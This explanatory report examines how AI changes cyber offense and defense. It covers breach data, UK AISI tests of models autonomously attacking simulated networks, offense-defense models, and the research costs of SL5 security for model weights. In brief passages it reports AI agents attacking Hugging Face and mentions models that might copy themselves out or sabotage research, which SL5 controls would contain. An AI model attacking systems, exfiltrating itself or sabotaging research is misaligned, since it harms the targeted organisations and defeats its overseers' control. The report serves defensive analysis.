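Records of real breaches show which methods attackers choose. Verizon, a telecom company, collected data from almost a hundred contributors for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 breaches up to November 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials comes from SecurityWeek. The previous year's shares, in brackets, come from the earlier editions as Pesoli and colleagues cite them.

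| First way in | Verizon | Kutscher |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% (20%) | 32% (33%) |
| Stolen credentials | 13% (22%) | 9% (16%) |
| Email phishing | 16%, all phishing (16%) | 6% (14%) |
| Deceiving people in conversation, often by phone | 6% | 11% |

Verizon's figure for exploitation rose 11 points, while Mandiant's hardly moved. The two companies collect different kinds of cases, so neither figure measures all breaches. According to Security Point Break (2026), Verizon's figure for stolen credentials fell partly because Verizon changed its method and now counts pretexting (deceiving people with an invented story) separately.

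AI is probably not the main cause of the rise. Verizon's researchers attribute more of it to organizations that can't keep up with installing fixes, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), although they expect new models to make matters worse. The median attacker in Verizon's data used AI, or looked into using it, for 15 known techniques. But most of the malicious software that AI helped to write did things that existing programs already did, and less than 2.5% of it involved uncommon techniques. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI.

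By the end of 2025, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities published that year, so a thousand more known bugs do not mean a thousand more attacks. But attackers move quickly on the flaws they choose. Kutscher reports that exploitation now begins an estimated seven days before the fix comes out, on average, though a few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could make that average much earlier. VulnCheck found that attackers had used about 29% of the flaws newly known to be exploited in 2025 on or before the day of publication, so a prompt fix could still have helped with most of them.

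Both datasets are a good guide to what attackers did with the models of 2025, but they end before Mythos Preview appeared and before the attacks with AI agents that officials reported in autumn 2026. They also omit some of the most expensive exploits, because the spies who buy them choose targets that seldom report a breach or never notice one.

### Models that carry out whole attacks

Finding and exploiting flaws is only part of an intrusion, because an attacker who gets into one computer usually has to move through a network to reach what he wants. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

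In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

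These networks were easier targets than most real ones. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It also started with access to the network, so the tests did not cover breaking in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. Many clinics have networks like that. AISI also concluded that nobody could yet say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

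Some people think the alarm about Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites the objection that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber tests. The similar results could justify less concern about Mythos or more about GPT-5.5.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. At list prices for Opus 4.6, these would cost between $500 and $2,500. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $2,000. So the model may not be much cheaper than the expert for a single attack, especially if it fails more often than it succeeds. But a criminal group that can't hire a hundred experts for the weekend could run a hundred copies of a model.

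### Pessimists and optimists

The shortage of skilled people is central to the pessimistic case. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a lack of human experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. On this view, the price of one attack matters less than the number of attacks an attacker can run at once.

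*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, points instead to the growing cost of running the best models. An attacker can spend heavily on one target, while a defender has to protect everything they own. In the invented example, the cost of running the model would have to rise tenfold, from $20 to $200 per candidate, to equal the cost of validation, so this problem still looks some way off for bug-finding. It is more serious for a defender who has to pay for a capable model to monitor their network day and night.

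Optimists reply that defenders have the complete code, the tests and the authority to change the software, and that one fix to a shared program can protect everyone who installs it. Georgetown University's CSET thinks defenders could gain more than attackers because defenders can slow intruders down, but only if AI does defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that AI can be reliable at finding bugs. It is less certain that defenders can keep up. Verizon found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the U.S. government lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier.

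Several forecasts give different answers for the short and long term. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first, because AI shortens key stages of an attack. In the longer run, defenders could search for flaws, fix them and watch for intruders continuously instead of occasionally. Paul England, one of the consultation's co-authors, told the National Academies that the short-term outlook was "concerning" and the longer-term one "cautiously optimistic". Neither England nor the National Academies said when the attackers' early advantage would end, and people setting security budgets would most like to know that.

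Attackers' advantage from AI may end at different times for different organizations. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that attackers have an opening because defenders adopt AI slowly, which it blames on a security bureaucracy preoccupied with compliance. It expects the largest organizations to gain the most from automated defense because they have the most data to train it on. Mozilla received Anthropic's first reports in February and was fixing hundreds of AI-found bugs by April, with help from more than 100 people. A town government that needs a year to approve new software will be exposed for much longer.

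## When both sides spend more, who gains?

Attackers and defenders can often buy the same AI tools, so both may get better at finding flaws together. Who gains depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop them. Strategists have often given this as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars to one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argued that the balance changes as both sides spend more, and that the added spending can favor attackers at first and defenders later.

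Garfinkel and Dafoe compare defense to a wall along a border. Half a wall does little because an invader can walk around it, so the second half is worth far more than the first. France built the Maginot Line along only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

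### Ten flaws

A simplified illustration shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and each has the same chance, p, of finding any one flaw. The defender fixes everything it finds before an attack comes. The attacker can then use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender misses it, which has a probability of p(1 − p). The chance that he has at least one usable flaw is

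1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

When both sides have poor tools, the attacker finds few flaws. With better tools, each side finds about the same number of flaws, but often different ones, so the attacker can use those the defender missed. Once both sides find nearly every flaw, the defender has missed very little that the attacker could use.

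Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model calculates how many zero-days an attacker can expect to hold. They assume that the two sides find flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. They report that the same rise and fall appears when they allow for related discoveries and diminishing returns on effort.

The defender benefits when both sides find the same flaws, which may well happen if they use the same AI model. Suppose a system has ten flaws and each side has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the two sides' discoveries are independent, the attacker has a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the defender finds 80% of the flaws the attacker finds, that chance falls to 65%.

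Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a real program, so it is hard to tell whether better tools currently favor attackers or defenders. The overlap between the two sides' discoveries can help. If they search separately and equally well, the share of one side's discoveries that the other has also made equals p, the share of all flaws that each side finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who claimed in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover what defenders find, and a 2017 RAND study that supported his claim but not conclusively. Such low overlap suggests that p was low and that more spending on both sides would have helped attackers. But both works are much older than the models that found hundreds of bugs in Firefox.

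Defenders don't always catch up as both sides spend more. Missile defense is probably an exception, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, ten missiles against ten interceptors means one hit on average, while a thousand against a thousand means a hundred, so the ship is worse off when both sides spend more.

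Software could have a similar problem if programmers add flaws faster than defenders find them. Majumdar and Chavan prove that a defender will eventually deal with every possible attack if the number of attacks is fixed, each remaining attack has at least some minimum chance of being found in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. If there are ten flaws and each has a 10% chance of being found in any month, their formula gives 66 months to be 99% sure of having found them all. If the chance is 50%, it gives ten months. If new features keep making new attacks possible, the defender still deals with each attack eventually, but may never have dealt with all of them at any one time.

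Blocking every attack takes far fewer tests when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. If each test picks one of 100 possible attacks at random, repairing them all one at a time takes 519 tests on average. The average drops to 29 if the attacks belong to ten equal families and each repair blocks a whole family. Mozilla's redesign of Firefox was a repair of this kind, because it blocked one type of sandbox escape altogether.

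### Organizations that don't install the fixes

So far the defender has installed every fix. Suppose instead that both sides can find 99% of the flaws, but an organization installs only some of the fixes before the attack.

| Share of fixes installed | Chance that the attacker has a usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

Better tools for finding flaws reduce risk for an organization that installs every fix and increase it for one that installs half. As the chance of finding a flaw rises from 10% to 99%, the first organization's risk falls from 61% to 9.5%, while the second's rises from 63% to 99.9%.

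Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that most discussion of the offense-defense balance assumes defenders respond to growing danger. This overlooks trailing-edge organizations, which they say spend little on security and can't improve quickly. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

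Even large organizations can leave known flaws unpatched. The credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and patched its systems within days, except for an old application that its staff had overlooked. Chinese state hackers got in through that application in May and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax noticed the breach at the end of July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to keep an accurate inventory of its systems.

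Even so, most weak organizations, such as poorly protected clinics, have escaped serious attacks, mainly because attacking them wasn't worth anybody's time. Murphy and Stone give three reasons. An attack needed skilled human work at many steps, from choosing the target to moving through its network. Few people had those skills, and many of them could earn a comfortable living at a software company instead. Attackers also risked arrest, since investigators could often identify them by their working hours or the tools they reused.

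AI could make small clinics profitable to attack even if nothing changes at the clinics themselves. Suppose one attack in ten on a small clinic ends in a $20,000 ransom, so an attack brings in $2,000 on average. A criminal who has to spend $5,000 on each attack will leave the clinic alone. If AI cuts his cost to $500, he makes an average profit of $1,500 per clinic, or $4.5 million from attacking all three thousand clinics that use the same appointment software.

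Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all three protections. Attackers can hand much of the work to a model, people without training can attempt attacks, and AI-written tools give investigators fewer clues. AI also shortens the time an organization has to install a fix. One of them used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now far behind the best, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working only from public descriptions of the flaws and the record of changes to the code.

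The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows that slow updating can be expensive even without AI. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers. The attackers collected about $250,000 in ransom but caused more than $4 billion in damage, or about $16,000 for every dollar they received.

A possible objection is that attackers have held back for fear of provoking governments, and will continue to. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint gets harder to coordinate as more people are able to attack, and that attackers can't predict the damage anyway. For example, the group accused of attacking the Colonial Pipeline in 2021 said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

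A clinic that saves its money until attacks become common may struggle to find help, because if thousands of organizations wait, they will all want the same scarce security experts at once. The work can also take years, and in the meantime patients and customers bear much of the harm. The argument is persuasive, but Murphy and Stone's evidence consists mostly of surveys, early demonstrations and attacks that did not need AI. They can't say how large the increase in attacks will be or when it will come.

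They recommend that every organization put one senior person in charge of security, list all its systems, and measure how long it takes to install a fix. They also recommend that organizations check suppliers' security records before buying and use AI to review their own code. They suggest that governments set a legal minimum standard of care and let people sue organizations that lose their data through negligence. They concede that this might do little for small organizations, which may not know they could be sued.

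### Attackers who wear down defenses

Large companies do respond to attackers, and attackers respond to them. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models this as a contest in which a defender and an attacker each decide how much AI to use. For a system that an attacker would breach half the time if neither side used AI, his formula simplifies to

breach risk = h / (h + 1 + δd)

Here d is the amount of defensive AI and δ is how well each unit of it works. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger, which raises h from its starting value of 1, and finds ways around the defenses, which lowers δ. Bono calls this drop in δ the adversarial discount.

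In the following invented example, the attacker's AI doubles h from 1 to 2 and halves δ from 1 to ½.

| Defensive AI | Breach risk if the attacker has no AI | Breach risk if he has AI | What AI adds for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| Moderate (d = 4) | 17% | 40% | 23 points |
| Heavy (d = 40) | 2% | 9% | 6 points |

AI is worth more to the attacker against a moderate defense than against none, because there is a defense to wear down. A company that installs an AI system to spot intruders gives those intruders a reason to study how it works. But AI is worth least to the attacker against a heavy defense, and defensive AI lowers the breach risk in both columns, so the discount is not a reason to give up on defense. Bono even finds that the discount raises the best level of spending above the level in Gordon and Loeb's model, where attackers don't respond.

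Bono assumes that each extra unit of the attacker's AI strengthens attacks less than the one before, and also wears down the defense less. He proves that if defenses don't wear down too quickly, there is at most one outcome in which both sides use AI and neither wants to change how much it uses. When the contest has only one stable outcome, both sides end up there wherever they start. A defender who delays eventually reaches the same position but suffers more breaches on the way.

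His main result concerns organizations that have many systems to protect. A warning in the email system may help to catch an intruder in the billing system, but only if somebody connects the two. Bono compares the effect of one more unit of attack AI with the effect of one more unit of defensive AI, when neither side has used any yet. If a fixed team has to divide its attention among N systems, the ratio is

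R = R₁ × N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

R₁ is the ratio for a single system, and γ runs from 0, when a warning in one system doesn't help the others, to 1, when it helps every system equally. A ratio below 1 favors the defender. Suppose R₁ is 0.2 and the organization has ten systems. Without sharing, R is 2, so the attacker's next unit of AI has twice the effect of the defender's. The ratio falls to about 1.05 with γ at 0.1 and to 0.36 with γ at 0.5. With full sharing it returns to 0.2, however many systems there are. Sharing matters less if automated tools can watch additional systems at little extra cost.

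Good sharing also makes complicated attacks riskier, because an intruder who touches more systems leaves more clues. Bono shows that, under certain conditions, attackers do better with simpler attacks on a single system once sharing passes a certain level. He adds that a state with an important target would probably change its methods rather than give up.

Sharing warnings between organizations could help in the same way, but each organization would pay for its own contribution while others got most of the benefit. Bono therefore expects organizations to share too little. He also expects them to spend too much on private defenses that mainly divert attackers to somebody else. He argues for both conclusions but does not derive them from his model. The second seems less likely if AI lets attackers pursue every target at once, because a well-defended company would no longer divert them to its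 neighbors. The case for sharing would remain, and a small hospital could benefit from warnings that larger organizations had paid to collect.

### When deterrence costs too much

Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender who chooses its protection first and an attacker who sees that choice, then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The defender can pay for faster discovery, to find the flaw before the attacker does, or for faster repair, which here means ending a break-in sooner. If the defender finds flaws at rate m and the attacker at rate a, the chance of a break-in is a/(a + m). If the repair rate is μ, a break-in lasts 1/μ on average, and the attacker gains more the longer it lasts.

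An attack stops paying once m × μ reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher when a break-in is worth more to the attacker and when searching is cheaper for him. A defender can reach it through better discovery, faster repair or both, but may be better off stopping short of it. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, an extra unit of discovery costs 1.5 and an extra unit of repair costs 2, in arbitrary units of money. Their formulas then give these results:

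| Choice | Chance of a break-in | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 50% | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Some discovery and repair | 33% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Full deterrence | 0% | 3.4 | 0 | 3.4 |

The defender does best with partial protection, even though attacks continue. In this example, full deterrence is best only if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less.

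If outsiders lost just half as much from a break-in as the defender did, full deterrence would become the best outcome for everyone taken together, but the defender would still refuse to pay for it.

Cheaper attacks make deterrence much more expensive. If AI cut the attacker's search costs to a quarter, deterrence in the same example would cost about 10.4 instead of 3.4. In another example, where discovery and repair are cheaper but the attacker's costs fall to an eighth, the best plan puts all the extra money into repair. The defender's total cost is then 4.1, compared with 6.6 if it could buy only discovery.

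This advice is useful for a hospital whose computers stop working until somebody removes the intruder, but much less useful for an AI developer, who can't recall stolen model weights.

Neither model is evidence about how real attackers behave. Bono uses no data. Majumdar and Chavan call their numbers illustrative, and their simulations only confirm that their formulas describe their own model correctly. Neither model can be used to estimate how quickly attackers wear down an actual defense or what it would cost to deter them. Both also assume that attackers weigh gains against costs. OpenAI's agents gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face, so making the attack unprofitable might not have stopped them.

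### Do diminishing returns hold attackers back?

On a more hopeful view, attackers gain less and less from each increase in AI spending. In Majumdar and Chavan's race, if the defender's discovery rate is 1, an attacker who also searches at rate 1 gets in 50% of the time. At rate 3 he gets in 75% of the time, and at rate 9, 90%. His first unit of effort raises his success rate by 50 percentage points, while the last six together add only 15. In Bono's model, an attacker facing heavy defense has little to gain from AI. Murphy and Stone are pessimistic about weak organizations, but they expect defenders who can watch their whole network to win eventually, because an intruder has to do something noticeable to achieve his aim.

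An attacker's returns diminish when he concentrates his effort on a single target. Ten units of effort give him a 91% chance of getting into one clinic, but if he spreads them over ten similar clinics, he can expect to get into five. Diminishing returns may protect a company with strong defenses, but they also give attackers a reason to target many weak ones.

An attacker with many victims can still be limited by other work, such as negotiating ransoms and collecting the money. In 2026, criminals told an American company that they were too busy to take its payment, apparently because they had reached such a limit. How long these limits last will depend on how much of that work AI can also do.

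### Help for organizations that can't keep up

Free bug-finding tools would do little for an organization that doesn't install fixes. In the ten-flaw example, if both sides' chance of finding each flaw rises from 90% to 99% and the organization still installs half the fixes, its risk stays at about 99.9%. Raising the share of fixes it installs to 99% would cut the risk to 18%.

Installing a fix can also cost more than finding and preparing it. If 3,000 clinics each needed two hours of a technician's time at $100 an hour, they would spend $600,000 to install a fix that cost the software firm $3,600 to find and prepare. If the firm ran the software on its own servers, it could install the fix once for everybody. Murphy and Stone note that suppliers who host software this way fix it faster than customers who have to update their own copies.

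They want governments to pay for technology that helps suppliers deliver fixes faster, partly because it can protect thousands of organizations without the need to persuade each one to act. They also suggest that governments subsidize or provide security audits for small organizations without their own experts. AI could help auditors find forgotten systems like the one at Equifax. But every network is different, and somebody has to connect the tools and deal with what they find, so a subsidy for software alone would leave much of the work undone.

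A faulty automatic update can stop computers from working at many clinics at once. An intruder who takes over the supplier can use its updates to reach every customer, as happened with the software company SolarWinds. Bono points out that shared warnings can't prevent that first spread, though they may help to catch the intruder afterwards. It therefore makes sense to test each update on a few clinics first, and to spend more on protecting the supplier than any one clinic's losses would justify.

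Some equipment will never get an update. In 2014, programmers quickly fixed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that secures internet connections. But industrial controls and other products contained the same software, and their users had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to pass on the fix. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so their customers never got it. A hospital with a machine that can't be updated needs money to replace it, or help to keep it off the network.

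## How much would strong security slow AI research?

Frontier developers have the staff and money that a small hospital lacks, but the measures that might stop a capable state from stealing their models also hinder the people who build them. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, describes this objection in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* and argues against much of it.

He worries less about direct costs, such as guards and equipment, than about slower research. If a company lets fewer employees access the weights, fewer can contribute to the project. If each team learns only what it needs, fewer people look at any one problem. If the company requires government security clearances, it loses many of the foreign citizens on whom American AI companies depend.

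Writing shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival, would therefore be unacceptable. Most measures are far less disruptive, but adopting all of them at once would noticeably slow a company down, and in the extreme case could eliminate the lead that security was meant to protect.

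Some people who want the strictest security agree with much of this. Lisa Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to make the top level of RAND's security scale achievable for AI companies. In a talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*), she said that the usual government style of compartmentalization would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" and that security clearances take too long. She also doubted that anyone could persuade the best engineers to move to a data center in the desert.

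*Implications of the AI security gap*, a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes how strong security might change a researcher's working day. She waits for approval to run an experiment or use a new tool. A false alarm locks her out of her workspace until somebody unlocks it. She can't take much data out of an experiment because it might reveal something about the weights, and she can discuss the results with fewer colleagues.

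### What the strictest level requires

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since written a preliminary draft of the rules, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft covers only the requirements that take years to prepare. Security staff from several AI companies contributed to it but don't necessarily endorse it.

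A developer would move work on its most valuable models to a network with no connection to the outside world. The network could link several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. It would contain smaller networks, called weight enclaves, that hold the models' weights. The developer would have to train and run these models inside an enclave, and each enclave would have to fit in a single facility.

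Programmers could not write code interactively inside an enclave, because they would have to get each piece tested and cryptographically signed before it ran there. A researcher who studies a model's inner workings might normally try twenty small changes in an eight-hour day, each depending on the last. If every change had to wait an hour for approval, she could try at most eight.

The rules would be looser on the rest of the isolated network, where researchers, and AI models doing research, could run unreviewed code on confined machines. But the rooms would still have almost no windows, and no wireless devices, cameras, microphones or video calls. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times.

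The limit on outgoing data may disrupt research most. Hardware would cap how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large to send under the cap would have to travel on encrypted drives. This is a serious problem for training runs spread over several sites, which have to keep exchanging large updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible or need very different methods. As a speculative example, they suggest that people could carry updates between sites on drives once a day.

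### Protecting ideas as well as files

Strong security burdens more people if the developer also wants to protect its algorithmic insights, which are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a rival who stole a year's progress could do the same work with about a third of the computing.

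Their RAND report applies the five-level scale to insights.

| Level | Examples of what it adds | Expected burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Encrypted disks; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Minimal |
| 3 | No personal devices for research; limits on copying and screenshots; monitoring of staff behavior | Noticeable |
| 4 | Remote work only from approved places; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships; review of publications | Likely to reshape the organization |
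| 5 | No remote work on protected insights; nobody working in two top compartments; living quarters on site | Severe |

Someone who finds a better way to train models may need to know about data, chips and mathematics. The level 5 ban on working in two top compartments would make such people much less useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this requirement particularly challenging for AI research.

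A developer could protect different assets at different levels, such as its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought the weights were the more likely target. Most researchers would then be exempt from the travel rules, though those who need the weights would still work under strict controls.

The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study disagreed sharply about whether protecting research insights was worth the lost productivity. Both sides generally accepted that strong attackers required strong security, and that strong security would significantly reduce productivity.

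### Has anyone measured the loss?

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much research an AI developer loses to strict security. The burdens in the table are judgments by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, based on a workshop with 20 participants, eight interviews and earlier literature. Most of the participants were security specialists, and only one had expertise in AI research.

Other claims have weaker support. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, argues that SL5 would be very costly, especially because it would slow development, but it notes in a footnote that this is an impression from conversations with security people. Brundage's 50% is hypothetical. Developers could get better evidence by recording how long teams wait for approvals before and after a new rule, but they have little reason to publish the results.

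Biology offers a rough comparison. In 2002 the United States tightened its rules on research with dangerous pathogens. *Pathogen Security* reports a study in which Dias and colleagues counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after the change.

| Organism | Papers before 2002 | Papers after 2002 | Cost per paper compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
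| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella*, not covered by the rules | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If *Klebsiella* shows what would have happened without the rules, they made an anthrax paper 3.7 times as expensive and an Ebola paper 1.5 times. Either increase would be very large for an AI developer. But funding for the regulated pathogens also grew after the September 11 attacks, and the total number of papers on them rose. Dias and colleagues didn't consider whether scientists had moved to more expensive kinds of research, and they admit that their data are weak. The study shows that tight security can accompany a large fall in output per dollar, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI.

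### Large files and slow connections

AI researchers can also work remotely, which anthrax researchers cannot, and this is Brundage's main point in reply. Almost all users of a model, including most researchers at the company that trained it, can work without direct access to its weights. They can query the model and even fine-tune it through a controlled interface.

He compares weights to the private keys behind secure internet connections. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Their owners routinely keep them safe, even though people all over the world depend on them every day.

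Weights are also large. A model with one trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, would take up 8 trillion bits. The time a thief needs to copy it out depends on the speed of the connection.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days |
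| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

A link limited to one megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words of plain text every second, enough to keep 5,000 people reading without pause. Research staff who only need the model's answers would hardly notice the limit.

A cap on the data leaving the enclave would affect AI agents. Ten thousand agents each sending out 100 words a second would need about 48 megabits a second, and a thief using that whole connection could steal the weights in two days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes from its answers before they leave the enclave. If the notes make up nine-tenths of the text, this would reduce the bandwidth the agents need to about 5 megabits a second and lengthen the theft to 19 days. Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap to each developer.

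A cap also depends on somebody watching for leaks. Ninety-three days should be long enough to notice a steady leak, but a thief who can compress the file to half its size needs only 46. The cap doesn't protect small secrets, because ten pages of notes on a training method would get out in about a quarter of a second.

For this reason Brundage would concentrate on protecting the weights and accept that many algorithmic insights will leak. He concedes that rivals can train a similar model on the original model's answers, a method called distillation, but he doubts that these copies will always be good enough to remove the incentive to steal the weights.

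His reply seems right for the many people who only need to query a model. It applies less to people who train models or study their inner workings, because they have to work more directly on the weights. The total slowdown therefore depends on how much of the important research these people do, and no one outside the companies knows that.

### Sharing the cost

Some of the expense comes from each company solving the same problems separately. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, concludes that the common security standards were not designed for AI training, so developers have to improvise. Ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic between chips. Investigating an alarm can also mean stopping a training run. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a two-day stop wastes $9.6 million.

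Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to help pay for tools that many developers could use. One is confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the rest of a computer while a protected chip processes it. He also wants free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. If five developers each need the same $100 million tool, building it once saves $400 million. This is Varian's "best shot" case, so each developer would prefer that another pay for the tool.

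Some security research has been shared. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a report on running models over encrypted data, partly to protect weights. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, examines threats to AI data centers and makes basic recommendations that anyone can use.

The most ambitious design so far is RAND's, and it is for running finished models. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could run models for users at SL5 at all. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) says they could build suitable facilities now with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses links that physically carry data in only one direction, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components work as intended.

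These facilities would have limited connections and fixed software, and few people could enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions make them unsuitable for many other uses. A research team that changes its software every day could not do much in one. The design therefore helps more with protecting a model after training than with protecting it during research.

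### Would real SL5 stop the work?

Skeptics think all this underestimates the attacker. A top state might make the theft one of its few highest priorities and keep trying for two years. Skeptics think that to keep such a state away from a file in daily use, a developer would have to restrict its staff so severely that research would nearly stop. A company that had refused the restrictions would then take its place at the frontier. They also expect companies to reject the expensive measures, adopt weaker ones and call them equivalent.

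The SL5 draft gives them some support. It replaces government clearances with private vetting, but Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure whether that will be enough, or whether encrypted lines between sites can withstand a capable state. Current AI chips also lack some of the protections the draft requires. Private vetting and links between sites make the rules easier to work under, but an attacker might get in through either one.

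Strict security rules can create new flaws. SL5 limits outside software, so a developer might write its own replacements for hundreds of public tools. *Implications of the AI security gap* points out that far fewer people would use the replacements, so more of their flaws would go unnoticed.

A developer that fails to stop the most capable states can still stop nearly everyone else. A state that steals a model has reasons to keep it from terrorists and criminals, while a criminal gang might sell it to anyone. Although the skeptics have a strong case against promising complete protection, their case against measures that reduce the number of possible thieves at moderate cost is weak.

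### How much slowness is protection worth?

This calculation uses invented numbers to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a foreign rival, the rival has a 50% chance of stealing its weights within a year, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. Without better security, the developer would lose three months of its lead on average. Complete protection is therefore worth up to three months of delay, which is a 25% slowdown over one year.

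| What changes | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| The lead is three months | 12.5% |
| The yearly chance of theft is 20% | 10% |
| Security halves the chance of theft instead of removing it | 12.5% |
| The measures stay in force for two years | 19% |
| The measures stay in force for three years | 15% |

The figure falls over time because delay accumulates. A theft can eliminate the six-month lead only once (assuming the developer doesn't rebuild it), but a 25% slowdown adds three months of delay every year. After two years, the developer would have no lead left. The 50% slowdown that Brundage mentions would eliminate the lead in one year.

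The effect of a slowdown also depends on who else slows down. If one American developer alone slows down by 25%, a domestic competitor three months behind will catch up within a year without stealing anything. If all American developers slow down by the same amount, they stay in the same order, but their shared lead over foreign rivals shrinks.

Companies are aware of this. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", in a passage reprinted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). According to AI Lab Watch, companies also can't easily prove how secure they are. Each may suspect the others of cutting corners, even when they aren't.

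The calculation leaves out harm to the people a thief might attack with the stolen model. Counting that harm would justify a larger slowdown, as would counting the risk from the developer's own models. Thiergart and colleagues expect many of the defenses against states to also help contain a model that tries to copy itself out of the developer's systems or sabotage research, which is a considerable extra benefit given the break-in at Hugging Face.

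### Preparing early and switching on late

Delay accumulates, so a developer should keep the strictest measures in force for as short a time as it safely can. A 30% slowdown sets research back 3.6 months if it lasts one year and 10.8 months if it lasts three. The SL5 Task Force has planned for this. It wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

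Sella Nevo, who helped write RAND's original scale, makes the same case to the U.S. government in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until models become dangerous or important enough. Until then, researchers can carry on as before while engineers and builders prepare.

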